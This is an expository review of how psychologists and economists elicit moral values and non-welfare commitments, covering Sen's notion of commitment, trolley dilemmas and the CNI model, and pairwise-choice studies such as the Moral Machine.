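# Eliciting moral values and non-welfare commitments through surveys and experiments

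## What counts as a moral value and as a commitment beyond welfare

Moral values are the general standards by which people judge conduct and justify their own. Psychologists have tried to measure them since the 1930s, and economists have since added their own methods. Researchers put dilemmas to volunteers, ask them to choose between pairs of described options, have them rate lists of principles, and offer them money for things they call sacred. Much of this work bears on the old question of whether everything people value morally comes down to somebody being better or worse off, or whether people also hold commitments they would keep even if nobody gained. The answer matters to anyone who decides on other people's behalf, now including developers who choose which values an AI system acts on.

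### One refusal, four descriptions

A woman inherits an old forest. She turns down a timber company's good offer for it and says that nobody should fell those trees. Her refusal and her statement might have several quite different explanations.

She may have a desire for the forest to go on standing. A desire is a pull towards some state of affairs, and she can have one without comparing it with alternatives or approving of it. She could also want the money and wish that she didn't. A preference is comparative. She ranks keeping the forest above taking this particular sum, and the ranking might reverse at ten times the price. A moral judgement is a verdict that an act is right, wrong or permissible, here that felling the forest would be wrong. It can differ from what she wants and from what she does. She may think felling the forest is wrong and sell anyway because she is in debt. Or she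 may keep the forest only because she likes walking in it, and think that a neighbour who sold would do nothing wrong.

A value is more general than any of these. In the most widely used definition in psychology, from Shalom Schwartz, values are desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles (summarised in Steinert 2023, *Psychology and Value*). If the owner values protecting nature, that will affect how she votes and what she buys as well as what she does about these trees. Her dislike of the timber company is an attitude, because it concerns one object. Blocking the sale is a goal, which she can achieve and then stop pursuing. Kurt Lewin, an early theorist of the difference, pointed out that fairness guides what people try to reach and is not itself something they try to "reach". A trait such as stubbornness might explain her refusal, but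 she would hardly offer it as a justification, as people do with their values.

Not every value in Schwartz's sense is moral; his list includes power and hedonism. A value becomes moral when a person uses it to judge acts right or wrong, and researchers can miss this if they ask respondents only how important something is to them. Likewise, the questions "would you sell?" and "would it be wrong to sell?" measure different things, even if researchers publish both results as findings about values.

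### Welfare, and how a definition can swallow the question

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Being good for someone is different from simply being good. *Well-Being*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Similarly, giving money to a charity may be morally good, but it may or may not be good for the giver. Some philosophers have doubted that "good for" means anything distinct. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that when I call my pleasure good for me, I can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that my having it is good. *Well-Being* replies that Moore's translation leaves out the idea that somebody benefits.

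Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, a division for which the Happier Lives Institute, in *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), cites Derek Parfit's work of 1984:

- Hedonism: a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it.
- Desire theories: a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants.
- Objective list theories: some things, such as friendship or knowledge, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

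The desire theory of welfare makes it hard to identify commitments beyond welfare. On its standard form, a desire is fulfilled if the desired thing happens, even if the person never feels satisfied or finds out. Suppose the owner of a forest puts it in trust, moves to another continent and never hears of it again. If the forest is still standing thirty years later, as she wanted, an unrestricted desire theory implies that her life has gone better for it. The same reasoning applies to a promise to the dead, or a wish that strangers get a fair trial. If caring about something means wanting it, and getting what one wants is a benefit, then every successful commitment benefits someone by definition, and no survey could show otherwise.

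A similar problem arises in economics. Under the theory of revealed preference, economists infer that someone who takes x when y was on offer prefers x. They give x a higher number and call that number utility. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objected that on these definitions anyone whose choices are consistent will appear to maximise their own utility, whether they are a single-minded egoist, a raving altruist or a class-conscious militant. Sen noted that Joseph Butler had already argued against this kind of reasoning in sermons published in 1726.

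One fix is to count only desires about a person's own life toward her welfare. Her wish to walk in the forest then counts, but her wish that the forest outlast her does not. The line is blurry, because she may also want to be the person who saved the forest, which is a desire about her own life. Objective-list theories also have trouble separating morality from welfare, because if moral virtue is on the list, every kept promise makes its keeper better off. So anyone who asks whether people hold non-welfare commitments must first choose an account of welfare narrow enough that the answer isn't settled by definition. A non-welfare commitment is then a value that a person would uphold even if doing so made no one better off, such as keeping a promise to the dead.

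### Sympathy and commitment

Sen was arguing against the economist F. Y. Edgeworth's 1881 maxim that self-interest alone moves every economic agent. Sen thought that people depart from it in two ways that economists tended to conflate. In sympathy, concern for others affects your own welfare, as when knowing that someone is being tortured makes you sick. In commitment, knowing about the torture leaves you no worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Acting from sympathy is in one sense egoistic, since relieving the other person's pain relieves your own. Commitment, Sen wrote, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare" (quoted in Understanding Society, *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012).

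Sen gave two definitions of commitment. On the narrow one, a person acts from commitment when choosing an act that they expect to yield less personal welfare than another available act. This excludes people who end up worse off only because they miscalculated. The wider definition also includes choices that happen to serve the chooser best, provided that the person would have chosen the same way in at least one situation where that choice did not. Sen admitted that this is hard to establish, even about oneself, because we do not always know what we would do if things were different.

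The timber company sees the same refusal whether the forest's owner acts from sympathy or from commitment. She acts from sympathy if she refuses because the thought of her neighbours' grief makes her miserable. If her own welfare would be the same either way and she refuses because she thinks felling the forest is wrong, she acts from commitment.

Sen made the point with two boys who find two apples, one large and one small. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B takes the large one. A protests that this is unfair. B asks which one A would have taken, and A says the small one. B replies that A has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. B's logic would hold if A's hypothetical choice came from sympathy, because A would then have lost nothing. A's angry protest suggests that it did not, which the choice of the small apple alone could not have shown.

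The philosopher Geoffrey Brennan doubted that the two-apple example shows commitment at all, and Peacock, in a chapter on that dispute, describes A instead as a boy following a norm. This reading does not clearly make self-interest the explanation for A's behavior, but it shows that even such a simple case requires a lot of interpretation.

Economists gave each person a single ranking of options and expected it to represent the person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. Sen wanted to keep these apart. One ranking orders the options by the person's welfare, sympathy included; another orders them by isolated self-interest; and another describes what the person chooses. A moral ranking may match any of these or none. Observing behaviour reveals at most the ranking of choices, so Sen concluded that evidence for commitment must also come from other sources, "including introspection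 and discussion". This is a strong justification for survey research on moral values, though introspection may still give the wrong answer.

Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that the chooser's reason for acting, rather than the expected effect on the chooser's welfare, distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If so, an experimenter could measure welfare perfectly and still not know whether a choice came from sympathy or commitment.

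Sen's idea of commitment also differs from the one that matters here, because it requires only that a choice depart from the chooser's own welfare. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger out of duty, expecting to end up worse off, shows commitment in Sen's sense, but the whole point of the act is the stranger's welfare. A non-welfare commitment requires that the choice depart from everybody's welfare, so evidence that people are unselfish is not enough to show that they have such commitments.

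### Commitments that do not aim at anyone's good

Some non-welfare commitments limit a person's own acts. The owner promised her dying father that she would never cut down the forest, and she thinks the promise binds her even though he can no longer gain or lose by it. She might refuse to cut down one tree herself even if her refusal led somebody else to cut down two. Sen returned to this in a later paper, *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, which argues that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even unselfish goals.

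Other commitments concern who gets what, and whether they deserve it. Suppose the owner does sell, and the money would do as much good whether it went to an absentee cousin or to the villagers who tended the forest for decades. Someone who insists that it go to the villagers cares about something besides how much good it does.

People also value things that have no welfare. The owner may think an ancient forest is worth keeping, as a great painting is, regardless of the pleasure anyone takes in it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry describes a possible world that contains a single Vermeer and nobody to look at it. Anyone who thinks this world is better than an empty one rejects welfarism, the view that well-being is the only value. The forest is a less clear example than the painting because birds and deer live in it and can fare well or badly, and the same entry allows that a plant's life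 may be good for the plant.

These commitments differ in content, and each can be weak or strong. An owner might hold any of them and still accept a high enough price. An owner who would refuse every price treats the commitment as a sacred value.

### Holding welfare fixed

The natural way to look for a non-welfare commitment is to hold everyone's welfare fixed, change something else, and see whether the judgement changes. Suppose w_i(x) is how well person i's life goes if x happens, and two cases x and y have w_i(x) = w_i(y) for every i. The owner fells the forest in both cases, but only in x had she promised her father to spare it. If a respondent condemns the felling in x and permits it in y, something other than the stated welfare is affecting the verdict. If the verdict is the same in both cases, it shows only that the promise made no difference to this respondent, and another factor,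 such as the age of the trees, still might.

This strict form of the test cannot detect a concern for equality, because holding each person's welfare constant also holds its distribution constant. To detect that concern, researchers have to hold only total welfare constant and vary how it is distributed. The strict form can still detect a concern for desert, since an experimenter can keep everyone's welfare the same and change what they did to earn it.

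Three confounds can produce a changed verdict, or a stubborn one, without any non-welfare commitment behind it.

**Suspected hidden harm.** Respondents who are told that felling the forest will hurt no one may not believe it. They may think of floods downstream, the woodpeckers, or a neighbour who would grieve. The experimenter has then held welfare constant in the scenario but not in what respondents believe. Asking them what they think would happen helps somewhat, but someone who has already condemned the felling may look for a victim afterwards to justify that judgment.

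The owner may keep promises because life usually goes better when people keep them, and because people who start making exceptions tend to make too many. She will then refuse to break this promise even when breaking it would make nobody worse off, and she will seem to have a non-welfare commitment although her reasons are entirely about welfare. A better question is whether she would still feel bound by the rule if promise-keeping did no good in general. Hardly anyone has experienced such a world, so people's answers may be unreliable.

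Economists call the satisfaction of giving "warm glow". If the owner feels proud of turning down the money, or would feel remorse if she sold, then her welfare differs between the two cases and the experimenter has not held it fixed. Sen allowed that someone may know that neglecting her duty would bring remorse and still act from commitment, if her reason is duty and not escaping the remorse. The owner would also hardly feel proud of sparing the forest unless she already thought it worth sparing. So a warm glow makes a commitment difficult to isolate, but does not disprove it.

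### Saying, choosing and being right

Any instrument for measuring values must be reliable, meaning that it gives the same answer when researchers repeat the measurement and nothing relevant has changed. It must also be valid, meaning that it measures what its users say it measures. An instrument can be reliable without being valid. For example, if the owner rates "protecting nature" six out of seven every month for a year, the item is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of a non-welfare commitment if she has been thinking all along of clean drinking water for the village. One useful sign of validity is that an answer predicts something else, such as what the person later does with a real forest or real money.

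A stated value is what a person says, in a survey or interview, that they value or would do. A revealed value is one that an observer infers from a person's choices when those choices have real consequences. Economists have often distrusted statements because making them has no real consequences and respondents will say whatever benefits them most. Sen found this assumption far-fetched and imagined a world where it held. In that world, a stranger asks a local the way to the railway station. The local points to the post office instead and asks the stranger to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open the envelope and look for valuables.

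Real choices have the advantage of requiring people to give something up, but the owner's refusal of a large sum could equally reflect a commitment, a fondness for walks or the hope of a higher bid. A sale would be just as ambiguous, since debt can force someone to sell even if they think felling is wrong. How far anyone can infer values from choices is a formal problem as well as a practical one.

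Even a perfect survey would only measure people's moral views. Suppose one found that nine in ten adults condemn felling old forests when nobody is worse off for it. That result would not prove the felling wrong, just as the opposite result would not prove that an owner who objected to it was confused. According to Steinert, the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband held that valuation and value need not coincide, though he also thought there would be no value without will and feeling. Concluding from the survey that the felling is wrong requires a further moral premise, for instance that a community's considered judgements deserve deference, which the survey cannot establish.

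## Sacrificial dilemmas: moral rules against better outcomes

An owner who refuses to cut down one tree herself, even to stop someone else from cutting down two, accepts a worse outcome to keep a limit on her own conduct. Psychologists have mostly studied such limits using cases about human lives. In a sacrificial dilemma, respondents read about a hypothetical case in which harming one person would prevent greater harm to others, then say whether the harmful act is acceptable or whether they would do it.

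The two standard cases grew out of work by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and you can pull a lever that diverts it onto a siding, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you are standing above the track next to a very large man. If you push him off, he will die, but his body will stop the trolley and save the five. Either act kills one person to save five, but people approve of pulling the lever more often than of pushing the man. Bago and colleagues found this difference in all 45 countries they studied, according to the review *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024).

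Psychologists call the choice that saves more people "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences for well-being. They call refusing that choice "deontological", after theories on which some acts are wrong whatever they lead to. A lot of confusion in this literature comes from forgetting that these labels only record which option someone picked. People can pick the deontological option without holding any principle.

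### Greene's experiment and the dual-process theory

In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they answered moral and non-moral dilemmas. They wanted to explain why people who would pull the lever won't push the man, and suspected that the thought of pushing somebody to his death provokes an emotional reaction that the thought of pulling a lever does not. They called dilemmas like the footbridge "personal" and those like the switch "impersonal". Personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions then associated with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate, while impersonal dilemmas produced more in regions associated with working memory. People were also unusually slow when they judged a personal harm "appropriate", which Greene and colleagues took as a sign that they had to overcome an emotional response.

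The dual-process theory of moral judgement grew out of this. On this theory, a fast, automatic emotional reaction leads people to reject harmful acts, while slower, deliberate reasoning about harms and benefits leads them to approve of acts that save more lives. The typical hard case is Crying Baby. Villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers when a baby starts to cry, and the mother must either smother it or let the soldiers find and kill them all. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, in *Moral Dilemmas*, give a fairly sympathetic account of the evidence. They report that hard dilemmas like this activated brain areas associated with conflict and cognitive control, and that a distracting second task slowed approvals of the sacrifice but not refusals.

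If the theory is right, a refusal to push the man may be closer to an automatic reaction than to a value. Respondents might reject it on reflection, and it would be odd to count it as a commitment.

Later work has weakened the evidence for the dual-process theory. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out that the 2001 scans compared scenarios, not answers, so they did not show that approving and refusing engage different parts of the brain. The regions involved also do many other jobs, which makes it risky to infer emotion or reasoning from their activity. Quinlan and Cohen defend a rival theory, in which people simply compare how much they value each option, but several results they cite are hard for the dual-process theory to explain whether or not theirs is right. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the reaction times in 2009 and found that the effect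 disappeared when they removed a few dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of people had approved of the harm. Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people for a hurried first answer and then a considered one. Both answers were utilitarian in about 74% of cases, and a refusal turned into an approval in only 11%. Tinghög and colleagues tested more than 1,400 people in 2016 and found that neither time pressure nor a distracting task changed how often they approved.

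### Why one answer is not enough

A single yes or no answer is ambiguous. Someone may approve of pushing the man because she cares a great deal about the five workmen, or because she doesn't much mind killing him. People who score high on psychopathy approve of such sacrifices more often than others do, and greater concern for humanity is unlikely to be the reason.

A refusal is also ambiguous, because in the standard cases refusing also means doing nothing. A respondent might refuse to push the large man off the footbridge because they think one must protect the person at hand, or just because they dislike intervening. The footbridge case alone can't separate these reasons. Gawronski and Ng describe a variant in which the man is already falling in front of the trolley and you could save him by grabbing his arm, but the five would then die. The first kind of respondent will grab his arm,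 and the second will let him fall.

To separate the possibilities, researchers have to give each person several cases in which the motives would lead to different answers.

### Process dissociation

In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied process dissociation, a technique from memory research, to two types of dilemma. In incongruent dilemmas, like the footbridge, the harmful act raises overall welfare, so a concern for outcomes favors the act while a rule against harm forbids it. In congruent dilemmas, the harmful act does not raise overall welfare, so both concerns count against it. An example would be a version of the footbridge in which pushing the man only spares the five workmen a sprained ankle.

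The model has two parameters. With probability U, the respondent's answer follows the outcomes, so that he rejects the harm in congruent dilemmas and accepts it in incongruent ones. If it does not follow the outcomes, then with probability D he rejects the harm in either type. If neither applies, he accepts the harm in both. This gives two equations:

P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U)D

P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U)D

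Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, and dividing the incongruent rejection rate by 1 − U gives D. If a respondent rejects the harm in 85% of congruent dilemmas and 45% of incongruent ones, U = 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40 and D = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

Now take someone who also rejects the harm in 45% of incongruent dilemmas, but in only 50% of congruent ones. Her U is 0.05 and her D is about 0.47. The two people would look identical on trolley cases alone. But she approves of harm almost as often when it achieves nothing, so it would be a mistake to attribute her approvals to concern for the greater good.

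Process dissociation does not solve the problem raised by the case of the man who is already falling. In all its dilemmas, the harmful option is an act that a norm forbids, so participants can reject harm only by doing nothing. A high D score might therefore reflect either adherence to a rule or a reluctance to act.

### The CNI model

To separate these, *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) added cases in which a norm requires action. Its CNI model has three parameters: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction over action (I).

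Each scenario comes in four versions. In one scenario, you direct a hospital in a developing country, and a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, a medication would stop the virus from spreading, but it would kill the student because she has an immune deficiency. In the other two, she will die unless you send her home for treatment, but moving her risks spreading the virus. In each pair, one version has a virus that is deadly to children and the elderly, and the other has a virus that causes only severe stomach cramps.

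With probability C, the answer follows the overall outcomes. Otherwise, with probability N, it follows the norm, which here means saving the student or not killing her. If it follows neither, the respondent chooses inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I in every case. The last column uses C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6.

| Possible action | Outcomes favour | Norm favours | Probability of choosing action | Example |
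|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the medication; virus is deadly | Action | Inaction | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.44 |
| Give the medication; virus causes cramps | Inaction | Inaction | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.14 |
| Send her home; virus causes cramps | Action | Action | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.79 |
| Send her home; virus is deadly | Inaction | Action | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.49 |

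A researcher can calculate C, N and I from the four rates alone. Making the virus deadly raises the rate of giving the medication from 0.14 to 0.44, so C = 0.30. The rates for sending her home also differ by 0.30, from 0.49 to 0.79. When the outcomes favour action and only the norm changes, the rate rises from 0.44 to 0.79. This difference of 0.35 equals (1 − C)N, so N = 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.50. The lowest rate, 0.14, equals 0.70 × 0.50 × (1 − I), so I = 0.60.

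The model has three parameters to fit four rates, so it can fail to fit. Real answers never match it exactly, so researchers look for the parameter values that bring the predicted rates closest to the observed ones, then test how large the remaining discrepancy is.

In the same example, process dissociation would use only the two medication versions. Their refusal rates of 0.86 and 0.56 give U = 0.30 and D = 0.80. This D combines a moderate sensitivity to norms with a preference for doing nothing, which process dissociation cannot separate.

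### What studies with the model have found

Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies with 16,532 participants, and their results for psychopathy show why it is useful to separate sensitivity to norms from sensitivity to consequences. People who score higher on psychopathy are much less sensitive to norms (r = −0.45), slightly less sensitive to consequences (r = −0.15) and slightly less inclined to inaction (r = −0.16). So they approve of sacrifices more often because they mind the harm less, and if anything they care less than other people about the greater good.

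The results on reflection make it harder to dismiss refusals to sacrifice someone as gut reactions. People who reflect more do pay more attention to outcomes, as the dual-process theory predicts, but the effect is tiny (r = 0.08). Reflection has a slightly larger effect on sensitivity to norms (r = 0.12), which the theory doesn't explain. In three British studies, telling people to think about reasons for their choices made them more sensitive to norms, regardless of how long they took.

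The wording of the question also affects people's answers. People asked whether they would do the act are less sensitive to norms than people asked whether it is acceptable (r = −0.15), and they lean more towards inaction (r = 0.22). In ordinary trolley cases these shifts cancel out, so researchers could easily miss the effect of the wording.

C and N are fairly stable over a month, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84, but I is not (0.41). There is also some evidence that N predicts behaviour outside the dilemmas. Ng and colleagues had people predict 70 simulated coin tosses in a task that let them lie about how many they got right. People with higher N cheated less when they stood to win $50, and also when each correct prediction sent ten cents to a charity, even though cheating would then have done some good. Sensitivity to consequences did not predict cheating for charity. This is decent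 evidence that N reflects something more general than squeamishness about killing, but it might be a broad trait such as honesty or agreeableness rather than a specific moral rule.

### Accepting harm and caring about everyone

Trolley cases capture at most half of utilitarianism. Utilitarians accept harming some people to help a greater number, but they also hold that everyone's welfare counts equally, including that of distant strangers. Guy Kahane and colleagues published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale in 2018 to measure these two commitments separately. Respondents rate their agreement with general statements. One subscale measures acceptance of instrumental harm, and the other measures impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone.

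The two subscales are only weakly associated in the general population, so willingness to push the man is a poor predictor of whether someone would give up much of her income for strangers. Refusing to push is also weak evidence of indifference to the greater good, because someone may be as impartial as any utilitarian about whom to help and still think it wrong to do certain things to people, even to help others.

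The studies in Gawronski and Ng's review partly support the distinction. Acceptance of instrumental harm is associated with lower sensitivity to norms (r = −0.44), but not reliably with higher sensitivity to consequences. Impartial beneficence isn't reliably associated with sensitivity to consequences either. It is associated with a weaker preference for inaction (r = −0.14), which Gawronski and Ng take as evidence against the claim that impartial concern plays no role in dilemma answers. However, such a small correlation, from six samples, does not show that impartial concern plays a substantial role.

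### Objections to the models

The psychologists Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, doubt that a preference for inaction can be separated from deontological judgement. "First, do no harm" is a deontological rule, and somebody who applied it consistently would repeatedly refuse to act, which the CNI model would record as a high I rather than a high N. Gawronski and Ng accept that both patterns could count as deontological, but they keep them apart because a single factor, such as the wording of the question, can push them in different directions. This seems right for measurement, but it means that the I parameter combines people who believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, which is a moral view, with people who would rather not get involved.

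Baron and Goodwin also object to the reversed cases. In one scenario, a surgeon could kill a patient to harvest his organs for others; in the reversed version, the surgeon could stop a colleague from doing so. The norm against killing is surely stronger than the norm requiring people to stop other killers, so the reversal changes the strength of the norm as well as its direction. It also changes the consequences, because overruling a colleague may provoke retaliation or weaken lines of authority, and the colleague might know something the surgeon doesn't. When Baron and Goodwin asked respondents directly, many disagreed with the researchers about which norm applied and which outcome was worse.

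The model's developers replied in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (2020). As Gawronski and Ng restate the reply, the parameters describe answers that conform to a rule, whether or not the respondent had the rule in mind, so respondents' views of the norms are irrelevant. A later check of each scenario found that both manipulations affected answers in all but one, which was about a ransom for an abducted journalist. Researchers now have 11 other scenarios to use.

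The reply preserves the model as a description of behaviour. But it means that N alone can't show that people hold a moral commitment, since an answer can conform to a norm for reasons unrelated to it.

Researchers also disagree about answers that go against both outcomes and norms, such as killing the student to prevent stomach cramps. Baron and Goodwin (2021), in a further article also titled *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, call these answers "perverse". In the worked example, the respondent acts in 14% of cases where both outcomes and norms count against acting, and fails to act in 21% of cases where both count in favour. The parameter I is the share of inaction among these answers, 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.60. If a respondent never gives such answers, researchers cannot estimate I. Gawronski and Ng reject the label because they think psychologists should not judge their participants' morals,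 but they concede the estimation problem. Baron and Goodwin suspect that many of these answers come from ambiguous scenarios. If so, a trait like psychopathy might be correlated with the parameters because it affects how people read the scenarios.

The order of the parameters is also arbitrary. If norms come before consequences in the model, the four rates in the table give N = 0.35 and C ≈ 0.46, instead of N = 0.50 and C = 0.30. The same answers then imply that the respondent cares more about outcomes than norms, rather than the reverse. Gawronski and Ng report that all the original findings held up when researchers reversed the order. Comparisons between groups therefore seem reliable, but claims that a person or population weighs norms more heavily than consequences seem unreliable.

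Quinlan and Cohen argue that both models assume that only the listed processes produce answers, that each process always favours the same option, and that people never make mistakes in carrying it out. A respondent who cares only about outcomes but picks the wrong option one time in five would reject the harm in 80% of congruent dilemmas and 20% of incongruent ones. Process dissociation would give her U = 0.60 and D = 0.50, a substantial deontological score for someone who follows no moral rule. The CNI model would correctly give her N = 0, but its C of 0.60 would understate her sensitivity to outcomes. The assumption that people make no mistakes therefore seriously weakens D as a measure of rule-following, and weakens N somewhat less.

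### Dilemmas from real events

Many critics think trolley cases are too absurd to reveal anything about moral life. In *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, Körner and Deutsch (2022) cite a survey in which about a third of participants were amused by the trolley problem and about two thirds by the footbridge version. To address this, they wrote dilemmas based on historical events. In one, you head the French agency for biomedicine in 2007 and must decide whether test hospitals should adopt a new criterion of death for organ donors. The criterion would save many people who need organs, but occasionally someone whom doctors could have revived would die. Others concern conjoined twins, cannibalism on a lifeboat and ransom for hostages in the Sahara. In six of the life-and-death dilemmas, the deontological option is to act, so refusing to sacrifice someone does not always mean doing nothing.

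In two studies with 789 participants in total, people found these dilemmas more realistic, less absurd and more engaging than the usual ones. The CNI scenarios also draw on real events. For example, the one about the student comes from the 2014 debate over bringing an American doctor with Ebola home from Liberia.

It is less clear that realism changes the answers. Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022), in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, compared a dilemma set in the pandemic with a version set outside it and found no difference in moral responses. But people chose the sacrifice more often when the proposed action seemed likely to work.

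Realism also makes it harder to control which consequences readers consider. Anyone who reads about paying a ransom will think about encouraging more kidnappings, whatever the text says about consequences. The bare trolley case is silly partly because its inventors removed such further consequences, and a realistic case brings them back to mind.

### From a refusal to a non-welfare rule

Suppose someone refuses to push the man. To conclude that she holds a non-welfare commitment, one needs all of the following:

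1. She believed the case as described.
2. Her answer was a moral judgement.
3. The judgement came from a rule about the act, and not from a reluctance to intervene or a mistake.
4. She would keep the rule even if keeping it made no one better off.

Respondents may not believe what a dilemma stipulates, particularly in the footbridge case. Shou and colleagues (cited by Carron and colleagues) found that people were less certain that the five would survive in personal dilemmas than in impersonal ones. A respondent who thinks the man's body won't stop the trolley expects pushing him to result in six deaths, so a utilitarian would recommend that she refuse. Researchers can reduce this problem by using more plausible cases.

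The second premise is safer if researchers asked whether the act is acceptable rather than whether the respondent would do it. A respondent who says "I wouldn't do it" may only mean that she would freeze or that she fears prison. People who face such a choice in real life also do not always do what others predict.

The CNI model helps most with the third premise. Someone who refuses to kill when killing would save more people, and who also steps in to save a life when doing so makes the overall outcome worse, isn't just avoiding action. The coin-toss results make it somewhat more plausible that such people take rules seriously in general. This is still weak evidence about any one person, because scenarios can be ambiguous and respondents can make mistakes.

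The inference usually fails at the last premise. She may value the rule against killing for its benefits, like an owner who keeps promises because promise-keeping does good in general. Even if she doesn't, her refusal makes the man on the bridge better off. She might think that his claim not to be killed for others outweighs their larger gain, which would still be a way of weighing people's welfare, though not a utilitarian one. The same is true in the hospital scenario, since the virus alone would not kill the student and withholding the medication saves her life.

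Crying Baby is a better test, because if the mother does not smother the baby, the soldiers will kill it along with everyone else. Refusing gives the baby at most a few more minutes of life. If a respondent accepts this and still judges that smothering the baby would be wrong, no benefit to anyone in the story can plausibly explain the judgment. Körner and Deutsch note for each of their life-and-death dilemmas whether the victims would suffer anyway, as in those about the lifeboat and the conjoined twins, so researchers could also run the comparison with real events. They would still have to rule out that respondents were secretly hoping for a rescue, or valued the rule against killing only for its general benefits.

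## Pairwise choice tasks and whether the answers are stable

Sacrificial dilemmas usually vary only one or two features, but many moral decisions depend on more. For example, of two patients who could receive a donated kidney, one might gain more years of life from it, while the other has young children and has waited longer. In a pairwise choice task, researchers describe two such options, ask which should have priority, and repeat the question with many other pairs. They then estimate from the choices how much each feature counts. Researchers have also asked the same people about the same pairs again days later to see whether their answers changed.

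### From choices to weights

The standard model goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. For two patients A and B it has the form

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = sum over features of weight × (A's value − B's value)

where P(A) is the probability that the respondent gives A the kidney. A positive sum means that she is more likely to choose A, and a sum of zero means that she is equally likely to choose either. The weights in this example are invented:

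| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Difference | Weight | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Child dependents | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Years on the waiting list | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.15 | −0.30 |

The last column adds up to −0.50, so P(A)/P(B) is e^−0.50, or 0.61, and P(A) is 0.61/1.61, or 0.38. The ratio of two weights gives an exchange rate. For this respondent, one child counts as much as 0.50/0.08 = 6.25 extra years of life.

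Researchers estimate the weights by finding the set that makes the respondent's actual choices most probable. With a single feature, they can do this by hand. If two patients differ only in that one has a child, and the respondent chooses the parent 62% of the time, the weight on having a child is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. With several features, researchers need many pairs in which the features vary independently. If patients who had waited longer also tended to have larger families, for example, researchers couldn't tell which of the two the respondent favoured.

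The size of someone's weights depends on both what she cares about and how consistently she chooses. Suppose a second respondent has the same exchange rates but weights twice as large. Her sum is −1.00, and she chooses A 27% of the time. She gives children the same priority relative to years of life as the first respondent does, but applies it more consistently. Ratios of weights are therefore safer to compare between people than the weights themselves. The model also implies that people will sometimes contradict themselves. The first respondent would choose A 38% of the time without any change in her values.

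### The Moral Machine

The largest study of this kind, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), used an online game in ten languages. In each round, the brakes of a self-driving car fail, and the player decides whether it stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. A session had 13 accidents. The game varied nine factors: whether those at risk were humans or pets, their number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether sparing them required a swerve. It collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and Awad and colleagues report over 2.3 million players.

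For each factor, "The Moral Machine experiment" reports the probability that players spared characters with one attribute minus the probability that they spared characters with the opposite one, averaged over the other features of the scenes. For age the difference was 0.49, which means players spared the young in roughly three out of four accidents where the choice was between young and old. The three strongest preferences were for sparing the young over the old, humans over animals, and more lives over fewer. Players also favoured people who were crossing legally, people of higher status, women and the fit. They had only slight preferences for staying on course and for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

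The strength of these preferences varied between regions. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their results, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Southern players also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and stronger preferences for sparing women and the fit. Players from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger number.

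The Moral Machine's players volunteered, so they aren't representative samples of their countries. Some evidence suggests that their answers reflect more than the game. Countries that differ more from the United States in the World Values Survey also differ more from it in the Moral Machine (a correlation of 0.49). But both measure stated values, so the correlation doesn't show how people would behave or which self-driving cars they would accept on the road.

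### When equal treatment is an option

Players of the Moral Machine could not answer that a victim's sex or age should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions, each about one feature. Half had to choose, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. On this question, 87.7% of those who had to choose between the groups would save the women, but 97.9% of those offered equal treatment chose it.

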